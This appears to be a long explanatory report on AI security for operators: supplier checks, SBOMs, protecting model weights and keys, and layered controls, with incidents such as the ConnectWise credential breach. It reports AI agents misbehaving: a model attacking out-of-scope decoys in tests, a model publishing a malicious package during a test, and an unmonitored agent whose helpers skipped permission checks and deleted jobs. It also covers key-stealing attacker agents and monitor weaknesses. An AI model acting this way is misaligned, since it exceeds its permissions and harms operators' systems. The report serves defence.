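The agencies urge organisations to use AI for defence, but in their joint guide they advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. One scenario in the Australian agency's May guide is hard to reconcile with this advice. A red team gives a model "relatively broad permissions" over data about the organisation's systems, identities and vulnerabilities, so that it can work out how an attacker might move between them. The task is sensitive because it produces a plan for breaking into the organisation.

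In its July notice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The agency refers readers to the joint guide in the same notice, so it evidently sees the low-risk rule as a starting point for agents, not a permanent limit.

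An operator could apply this to scanning in stages. An agent would start by reading a copy of the code and reporting any flaws. Next it could try to reproduce them on an isolated copy of the system, and later draft patches for engineers to merge. At the last stage it might make small changes without asking, but the May guide allows autonomous actions only if they are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Under that rule, an agent could tighten a setting on a test server, but a person would have to approve a change to the payment system.

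The notice does not specify how much evidence an operator needs before moving to the next stage. One useful measure is how often an agent attacks something outside its permitted scope. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber with a decoy service that it was not supposed to exploit. The model left the decoy alone in 99.93% of runs without the usual safety instructions and in every run with them. The previous version left it alone in 94.49% of runs without the instructions. At 99.93%, an operator running 10,000 scans would still expect about seven attacks on the wrong target, so the scanning agent needs the same network limits as any other agent.

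Starting small also leaves the problem of protecting sensitive information. Even a low-risk first scan that changes nothing reads the source code, which may contain passwords, and produces a list of unrepaired flaws. The May guide recommends keeping sensitive information out of unapproved AI tools and asking vendors where they process customers' data, how long they keep it and whether they train models on it. An operator that isn't satisfied with the answers can run an open-weight model on its own machines. This keeps its code in-house, but the scan will probably miss some flaws that the strongest models would find.

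## Checking suppliers

An operator can scan the code it writes, but most of the code it depends on comes from others. For example, a hospital that buys an AI agent to draft discharge letters relies on a model provider to train and run the model. The agent loads tools that other people wrote, such as a connector to the patient records and a free component that reads PDF files. Vendors of ordinary business software, such as backup and payroll, also have access to the hospital's systems, sometimes more than the agent has. The hospital can negotiate a contract with the backup vendor, but it will probably accept the model provider's standard terms, and it has no contract with the author of the PDF component.

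### How far to trust a supplier's word

If the backup vendor says that it fixes serious flaws within a week, the hospital learns very little from the claim alone, because the vendor could easily say this even if it weren't true.

Documents are better evidence. The vendor might show a written policy that defines "serious" and a list of past fixes with their dates. The hospital can compare those dates with public vulnerability records. But a policy describes what staff are supposed to do, and the vendor chooses which documents to show.

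An outside tester's report is stronger because the vendor did not write it. But the vendor usually chose and paid the tester, and it decided what the tester could examine. The report also covers only one version of the product in one month. A certificate omits these details, so the hospital should ask for the report's scope and any unfixed findings.

The contract determines whether the hospital can check the vendor's security itself. It might give the hospital each year's test report, the repair date for any flaw listed in it, notice of a break-in within 24 hours, and permission to have its own tester attack its copy of the product. These rights help only if the hospital uses them. If the vendor breaks its promise and patient data leaks, the hospital may get compensation, but that will not restore the patients' privacy.

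Even good evidence covers only a supplier's past security. An attacker could steal the supplier's password the day after the audit, so the hospital still has to limit what each supplier can access.

### The UK code and the European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification in April and a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. The standard builds on the code and on earlier guidelines from Britain's NCSC and the US agency CISA, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard is not law, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a companion ETSI document covers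 how to assess whether a system conforms.

The standard's 13 principles run from design to disposal, and use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Operators *shall* carry out due diligence on outside providers and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An operator that picks a poorly documented model *shall* justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. The justification might be that no other supplier existed.

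Others are only advised, not required, to provide much of the evidence that an operator needs. Developers should share their test findings with operators, both should use independent testers, and cloud contracts should support compliance. Developers do have some firm duties, such as notifying operators of security updates and telling them how the system uses and stores data. But an operator could meet its own requirements without ever seeing a supplier's test results, unless its contract entitles it to them.

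### What to ask

The agencies' guidance and the standard together suggest the questions below. The last column gives the kind of answer that would help an operator decide.

| Question | Who suggests it | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use AI to find and fix flaws in your own products, and how? | New Zealand's NCSC, Australian Signals Directorate | Confirmed flaws, fixes and the typical time between them |
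| What components does the product contain? | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | A machine-readable list for the version the customer runs |
| Who outside the company has tested it? | ETSI | A dated report with its scope and unfixed findings |
| How do you use and store our data? | ETSI | Location, retention period, and whether the data trains models |
| How will you help us handle changes to the model? | ETSI | Early access to new versions and a choice of version |

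The question of whether vendors use AI to look for flaws is new this year. The Australian agency wants customers to put it to vendors whose systems they already use, because a product that seemed safe enough two years ago may contain flaws that attackers can now find easily. Customers also need to know about repairs, because projects that scan with AI have found flaws much faster than they could repair them.

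A low number of findings can also be misleading. A vendor that reports 400 confirmed flaws and 380 fixes is more reassuring than one that reports three flaws and three fixes, unless the second can show that it searched as thoroughly. Vendors will be reluctant to share these figures if customers hold every flaw against them.

### What model providers publish

A model provider usually publishes a system card with each major model, a report on the tests it ran and their results. An operator can learn from the card which dangers the provider tested for and whether the provider's runtime safeguards were active during the tests. But the provider chose the tests and did not run them with the hospital's tools or letters, so ETSI's rule about re-running evaluations makes sense even for a well-known model. The hospital could test the model as it would test a new version, using old cases with the names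 removed.

Providers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these in December 2025 against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54%, so most providers could improve a lot by copying one another.

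The study's more useful findings for a customer are about who can overrule whom within a provider. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve providers scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Many companies write in their frameworks that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and a customer cannot hold them to that wording. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, so an operator that relies on a framework should save a copy and compare it with the next version.

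These scores rate companies' written commitments, which may differ from practice, so they don't measure how safe a company is. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks address disasters such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and a hospital would learn almost nothing from them about outages or patient data. Regulators may find the frameworks more useful. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California can fine a large provider up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what legally counts as a violation is unclear.

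Outside evaluations make customers less dependent on a provider's assessment of its own model, especially if the evaluator publishes the result, as American and British government testers did with Kimi K3. Often, though, the customer has only the provider's account of what outsiders found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards. This is good evidence that such a method is hard to find, but not that narrower ones don't exist, and Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance is currently impossible for any model.

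### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. Its main use is to identify affected products quickly when somebody announces a flaw in a component. In October, for instance, organisations had to find out which of their products contained PHP. An operator with an SBOM for every product can search for PHP and find the affected products and versions in minutes, instead of asking each vendor and waiting for a reply.

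The list is nested, because a component often contains others. Each entry gives a component's name, version and producer, and a standard identifier that software can match against databases of known flaws. In 2026 CISA and 17 partner organisations replaced the US government's 2021 description of what an SBOM should contain. They added, among other things, a hash for each component, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. They also want SBOM authors to state what they don't know, so that customers don't mistake missing information for a clean entry.

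An SBOM does not show whether a component's flaw affects the product. The product may never use the faulty part, and only the vendor is likely to know. A list for version 4.1 is not a reliable guide to version 4.2. The new document creates no legal duty, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

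On 12 May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 elements, in seven groups, that a software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI system should add.

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Who wrote it, when and with what tool |
| The whole system | 9 | How data moves between components and outside services |
| Models | 13 | Version, parent model, training method, hash of the model file |
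| Datasets | 10 | Source, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software libraries, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Filters against prompt injection, certifications |
| Performance | 2 | Results of robustness tests, uptime |

The system group would help the hospital most. It might show that the letter-drafting agent sends text to a search service nobody mentioned during the sale. Knowing the parent model matters too, because an operator that learns of a problem in an open-weight model could search for every product built on it.

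The list is much less informative about how a trained model behaves, because a tendency to obey hidden instructions is not a component with a name and a version. For example, Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro shared an architecture and a parent model and differed in some of their training data, but one was clearly better at hacking. A customer who read both lists could see that the data differed, but would have to test the models to learn how that affected them.

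The same goes for sabotage. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A record of where the data came from helps an investigator check a reported attack, but it does not warn the buyer. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, it can compute the hash to confirm that it has the file the developer released, but it cannot do this for a model it rents because it never sees the file.

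The G7 experts considered adding a system's level of autonomy to the list, which would help a customer judge how bad a compromise could be. They left it out, partly because countries may address it differently, and this is an unfortunate gap for anyone buying an agent. The list is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will bind companies once they take effect. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cyber agency, says the list is likely to change as AI develops.

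### Tools that an agent picks up as it works

A buyer normally checks a supplier before signing a contract, but an agent can add a new supplier halfway through a job by loading a package or calling a tool that nobody at the hospital has heard of.

The joint guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name that resembles a genuine one. If an AI agent looking for a PDF reader loads the fake one, the attacker's code runs with whatever access the agent has. The tool can also send the model text that contains instructions. Public registries make it easy to publish such tools; Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during a test.

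A software bill of materials (SBOM) written at the time of purchase will not include packages the agent loads later. The agencies therefore recommend a registry of trusted third-party components, alongside the approved tool lists that restrict what an agent may call. The operator can record each component's name, source, version and hash, and block anything that doesn't match. Someone has to review every update before it enters the registry, which can delay security fixes.

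Contracts do little here because many of these components come from volunteers who make no commitments to users. An operator has to rely on what it can check, such as whether the maintainers still fix bugs, how many of them there are and what the code does. An operator without time for these checks should give the agent fewer tools.

### One vendor's credential, hundreds of customers

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run IT for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup product copies clients' email, files and Teams chats. An administrator at each client grants the product broad permissions, and it then signs in automatically to that client's Microsoft 365 tenant (the client's separate area of the service). A single credential worked in every tenant that had approved the product, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service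 after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026).

Attackers obtained that credential, and when the breach became public, ConnectWise had not explained how. On 15 October they signed in as the backup service and went through customers' tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, the Chinese group that uses ARTEX, and counted attempts against more than 2,250 tenants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). The security company Huntress, which monitors many small firms, saw activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants. More than 300 of those sign-ins succeeded.

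The same group also ran a noisy password-guessing campaign that week against 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw no successful sign-in from it. The group achieved far more with the vendor's credential, and was much harder to notice, because customers had already approved the access.

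In one tenant, a ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator and added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own, within about five minutes. The new credentials would have worked until 2028, long after ConnectWise had cancelled the stolen credential. ConnectWise could not clean this up for its customers. It cannot see into their tenants and could not tell any particular customer whether attackers had been inside, as iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reported. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reported that the company also warned that switching off its connections did not reverse changes already made, and asked customers to check even dormant connections.

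At the same time, ConnectWise took its backup service offline to protect customers, so for days nobody could restore data from it. ConnectWise found no sign that attackers had reached the stored copies, but a customer hit by an unrelated ransomware attack that week would have had intact backups it couldn't use. A second copy with a different supplier, or on a disconnected disk, would have let that customer restore its data.

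A supplier questionnaire would probably not have revealed a credential that nobody knew was stolen. But a customer could have asked whether one credential opened every client's tenant, and decided whether to accept that. The clearest evidence of what would have prevented the damage comes from 16 tenants in fields such as national security and critical minerals, where the attackers tried the same method and failed. Most of those organisations did not use ConnectWise, so the attackers had no approved application to sign in as. A customer gets the same protection by removing every connected product it has stopped using.

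### Anthropic's business software

Large technology companies are also vulnerable through their suppliers. Cathedral, a startup that sells cyber security services to the US government, reported in early October that it had entered Anthropic's business systems while working under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other vendors' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages.

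The two companies agree on most of these facts. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day.

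Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the breach was and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral says that weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise the infrastructure of even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Both have reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software vendors, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

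The case suggests that the weak point was the software from Anthropic's suppliers, which did not hold out for days as Anthropic's own software did. Anthropic also had the best score for its written safety framework, which hardly covers sales software. The 12 hours don't show that AI agents are better than people at breaking in, because Cathedral changed its target when it changed its method.

RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* also reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only once the vendors confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. This was a sensible response, but an operator could go further by repeating the original attack to test the fixes before reconnecting. Few operators can manage for long without their sales or personnel system, so they should work out beforehand which services they could switch off. Anthropic's customers had their contact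 details exposed by companies they had never assessed and whose names nobody has published.

### When the supplier has to stop

A supplier can withdraw a service from its customers even if it hasn't been breached. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

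The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor flaws that were already public, and said that other models could find them without a bypass. The government's letter contained no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

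Due diligence on Anthropic's security would not have warned customers that the company would suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers could only have prepared to lose the models, and many would first have had to discover that they used them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for indirect connections, such as a sales platform or coding tool that calls one of the models. They should also check what their software does when a model stops responding, because it may fail or send the same data to an unapproved model without notice.

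A fallback model needs its own testing. The hospital could keep a second provider's model ready, use it for one day every few months, and have staff write the letters themselves if both models fail. Two American providers would give less protection than they appear to, because the US government could restrict both. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request. An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would keep running whatever happened to its developer, but the hospital would have to maintain it.

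### Operators that can't negotiate

A dental practice with eight staff will not get an audit clause from Microsoft or OpenAI, but it can still read what suppliers publish, choose between them and decide how much access to give each one.

In its April notice, written partly for small businesses, the Australian Signals Directorate advises them to choose suppliers that have shown a commitment to security and transparency. It also advises leaving patching to cloud services, which suits a business with no IT staff. But relying on one supplier concentrates the risk, as the ConnectWise case shows, because that supplier's mistake then reaches all its customers at once.

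Published evidence can show the difference between two similarly priced products. The practice can check whether the vendor says how to report a flaw, whether it announces its own security problems, and how quickly it fixed the last one. A vendor that has never announced a flaw may not be disclosing them. The practice can also email the vendor the questions in the table above. A vendor that ignores them before a sale is unlikely to be more forthcoming after a break-in.

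Small operators gain some bargaining power by asking together. A professional association could send a dental software company one set of questions on behalf of a thousand practices, and could base them on the ETSI standard. The managed service provider that runs a practice's computers could also question suppliers, because it buys for many clients. The practice should ask that provider which products it has connected to the practice's accounts. Many of the businesses affected in October had probably never dealt with ConnectWise directly.

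The practice can do the rest without anyone's agreement. Once or twice a year, it can check which applications are connected to its email and file accounts, remove the unused ones, and question any that can read everything. It should start with the supplier that could do the most damage, which may well be a cheap add-on that somebody approved years ago. It can also keep patient names out of tools that don't need them, make its own backup, and avoid long contracts so that it can leave a supplier that handles an incident badly.

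## Protecting the model, its keys and its servers

Choosing suppliers carefully doesn't protect what the operator holds. An operator that rents a model holds access keys, often on a gateway server that stores keys for several providers, and any use of those keys is billed to the operator. An operator that hosts a model also has the servers that run it and a copy of its weights. The weights, which earlier sections called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

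### Why a stolen copy matters

A thief who runs a stolen copy escapes the provider's filters, monitoring and account bans, and can train away the model's refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Removing refusals costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the stolen model already has the skills.

Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 to approved organisations, but the two have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report. The public version has more classifiers to block dangerous requests, but these are outside the weights, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos as well.

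An operator's own version of a model can also be sensitive because of the data used to train it. If a bank trains a downloaded model further on its customers' letters, a thief who steals the new weights may be able to recover parts of those letters.

### Guarding the file

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint advice for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes those that use a system someone else hosts. Most of its advice on weights still holds, and Anthropic's August report lists several of the same controls.

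The first step is to reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access, but gave no figures. Automated accounts matter as much as human ones because a backup program that can copy every disk can also copy the weights.

For the few people who still have access, the 2024 guidance recommends two-person control. For example, when an engineer asks to copy the weights to a new data centre, a second authorised person checks the destination and the reason before the system permits that one transfer. This stops a thief who acts alone or has stolen one person's password. It fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves requests without checking them.

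The guidance also recommends encrypting the stored weights and keeping the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards keys. A stolen disk or backup is then unreadable. But in an ordinary setup the server has to decrypt the weights into its memory to answer requests, so an attacker with full control of it can read them there. Operators therefore also need to harden the server by isolating the model's software in a restricted container or virtual machine, switching off unneeded hardware connections and allowing only approved programs to run.

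Limits on the rate of outgoing data slow down a thief who gets past the other controls. Sending a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *r* bits a second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights, at 1.4 terabytes, would take about 19 minutes at ten gigabits a second and 13 days at ten megabits a second.

The server still has to send its answers, though. Suppose it sends 1,000 four-kilobyte answers a second, which uses 32 megabits a second. If the operator caps the connection at 40 megabits a second, a thief using only the spare eight would need about 16 days to take the file. That is long enough for somebody to notice if they are looking. A 20-gigabyte model, the kind a small organisation might host, would take under six hours.

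### How secure the leading companies are

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US research institute RAND, to give developers and governments common terms for discussing security. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

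| RAND level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Anthropic's August 2026 report describes protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. The company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. On RAND's scale of security levels, this is roughly SL3 without full protection against insiders. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy recommends that the industry go further, to SL4 with protection against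 insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because it reflects badly on the company. Its statement about rivals is a competitor's opinion, but it fits the little other evidence there is. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most frontier companies had just finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The companies' written commitments aren't enough to establish how secure they are. Stelling and colleagues include controls against weight theft in "risk treatment", on which the median company scored 21%, and found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

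Outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's account, but not the parts about theft. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the section on AI that automates research in the company's February report. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of these reports. It had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

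The published report lists ten controls on the weights, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them without saying which. Hiding the gaps from thieves is reasonable, but an auditor could read the full version in confidence and then tell the public whether the controls work.

Anthropic expects protecting its models to get harder because it is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It also argues that blocking other ways of copying a model makes theft more attractive.

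One of those other ways is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a better model's answers. The August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the new model at high-risk tasks such as hacking. To prevent this, Anthropic gives customers summaries of the model's reasoning, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts improved less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

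### Insiders

Anthropic has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The company doesn't claim it can stop such insiders, which is uncomfortable because two-person approval and short-lived permissions are meant to restrain them.

Monitoring has gaps too. In an incident described in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers that skipped their permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The agents were not monitored, so Anthropic learned of them from the missing jobs. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. An insider who copied something without deleting anything could have gone unnoticed.

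In a different kind of insider case, OpenAI found a recording device on 30 September plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Security footage showed one of its engineers near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

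The engineer in the OpenAI recording device case pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to IThome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reported that prosecutors called the matter a national security concern in court and said more charges might follow, but that the complaint doesn't allege spying.

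OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is the company's own finding, made while the FBI was still investigating. Even if the allegations are true, they don't show whether OpenAI's controls on its weights work, because nobody has accused him of trying to get past them. Encryption and data limits can't stop a microphone from picking up research plans or the name of the person who approves transfers, so companies also need to search their meeting rooms.

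### Stolen access keys

Stealing an API key is much easier than stealing a model, and may give a criminal all the access they want. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It found that the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

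Criminals also steal keys to avoid paying for AI. Between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' ARTEX agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, copied the keys stored there, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model requests they needed to find more keys. Amazon, which uncovered the campaign, called it "self-sustaining".

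Amazon learned this because the agents sent some of their requests to its decoys, which imitated popular gateways to AI models. Software that uses a language model normally sends the relevant history with each request, so these requests included the agents' instructions and notes. Honest operators can expose their data in the same way. An employee who uses an unknown gateway because it is cheap may be giving its owner the company's documents.

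The notes named hundreds of targets. Amazon could not verify every outcome and warned that the attackers had not necessarily broken into every target. It linked the activity to Chinese groups with moderate confidence and described mostly simple methods. The agents tried default administrator passwords, half-finished installations, exposed configuration files and known flaws, and searched public code for keys, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026). They preferred gateways because one break-in could yield keys for several providers.

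An operator can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing keys regularly (known as rotation) and capping what each key can spend. Suppose a thief can use $100 of model time an hour (an invented figure) and steals a key at a random moment between two replacements. Without a spending cap, the thief could use an average of $50 of model time for each hour between replacements, so replacing keys twice as often would halve the average loss.

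| Protection | Average time the key works | Average cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| New key every 90 days | 45 days | $108,000 |
| New key every 90 days, spending limit of $200 a day | 45 days | up to $9,000 |
| New key every day | 12 hours | $1,200 |

A thief who uses up the daily spending limit also stops the operator's own service for the rest of the day. Giving each application its own key and limit confines the outage to the application whose key was stolen.

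To rotate a key without an outage, the operator creates a second key, switches its software over, confirms that the software works with it and then cancels the old one. If an attacker is already using the old key, the operator should cancel it first and accept the outage. If the attacker still controls the gateway, neither approach helps until the operator repairs or replaces it, because the gateway will receive the new key too.

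A key should also work only from the operator's network addresses. Columbus Post reports that in a separate case that Cloudflare investigated, attackers had obtained a token with no address restrictions or rate limits. Cloudflare saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour but didn't confirm that any succeeded. An address restriction blocks the use of a copied key from other addresses, but it doesn't block requests that an attacker sends through the operator's gateway.

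An attacker with a stolen key or account may do worse than run up the customer's bill. Anthropic has seen attackers use this access against the customer's own systems, staff or clients, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. It cites this as one reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers have asked it to keep no data, and they will have to weigh their privacy against this protection.

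Operators should keep their own records too. In November 2025, an intruder found credentials in a company's publicly accessible online storage and became an administrator of its Amazon cloud account in under ten minutes. Before running several AI models, the intruder checked whether the company was logging their use, according to Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS*.

### When anyone can download the model

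An operator that hosts an unmodified open-weight model doesn't need two-person approval to keep the weights secret, because anyone can download them, but it should still make sure that nobody replaces them with an altered version. The 2024 guidance recommends inspecting an imported model in a separate, secure area before use, because a model file can carry malicious code. Files in some older formats can run code when a program opens them. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of them.

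Closed weights are still worth stealing, even though strong open models are free to download. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the open model GLM-5.3 scored far below Claude Fable 5.1. This result doesn't support the view of the researcher behind rud.is, who considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which would make restricting Mythos rather pointless. But a particular closed model becomes less valuable to a thief as open models catch up with it, so good security may only need to delay the theft until they do.

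Because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, the operator has to provide its own filters, user accounts, usage limits and logs. The 2024 guidance advises recording inputs, outputs and errors, and having a way to cut all incoming connections at once. It also suggests cleaning all input to reduce prompt injection, which looks optimistic because the British NCSC doubts that anyone can fully prevent such attacks.

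A server that runs a model also has expensive hardware that attackers want for their own AI work, and it may store passwords for other systems. Amazon's decoy servers recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Attempts on other technology rose by about 80%. Because the servers were decoys, these figures measure attackers' interest, not how often real operators lose anything.

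Half of Amazon's new decoy servers received their first AI exploit within 107 minutes of going online, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024, and the fastest came after 87 seconds. An engineer who puts a model server on the internet and waits a few hours to add a password may already be too late. Amazon advises operators to set up authentication and network restrictions before they connect the server, and to include it in the same inventory and patching schedule as their other important systems.

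## How operating controls and model-level safety work together

Encrypting the weights, replacing access keys and putting a password on a model server protect an operator regardless of how the model behaves, but they don't affect what the model tells someone who has a valid key. Safety training covers only some of the gaps these controls leave, so an operator has to check each threat to find out which layer, if any, deals with it.

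### Six threats and three layers

In the table, "prevent" means a layer stops the harm before it starts, "detect" means it reveals the harm, and "limit" means it reduces the damage. The third column doesn't apply to operators that host their own models.

| Threat | Model-level safety measures | Provider's runtime safeguards | Operating controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prevent most attempts | Detect some hostile text | Limit what an obeyed instruction can do |
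| Malicious user | Prevent openly harmful requests, do nothing about routine-looking ones | Detect repeated misuse and limit it with bans | Prevent actions the user has no right to take |
| Agent pursuing its goal in an unwanted way | Prevent many cases | Do little, because the provider cannot see the effects | Detect and limit, but not harm within the agent's permissions |
| Outside intruder | Do nothing | Do nothing, unless the intruder uses that provider's models | Prevent, detect and limit |
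| Compromised supplier | Do nothing about stolen credentials, prevent some attacks through hostile text | Do nothing about stolen credentials | Detect odd sign-ins and limit what the supplier can reach |
| Dangerous knowledge in an answer | Prevent by refusal, or because the model lacks the knowledge | Detect and block some answers | Permissions do nothing; the operator's own filter blocks some answers |

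Operating controls provide nearly all the protection against intruders and compromised suppliers. The attackers who stole ConnectWise's credential signed in to customers' accounts directly, so safety training in a customer's AI model could not have hindered them.

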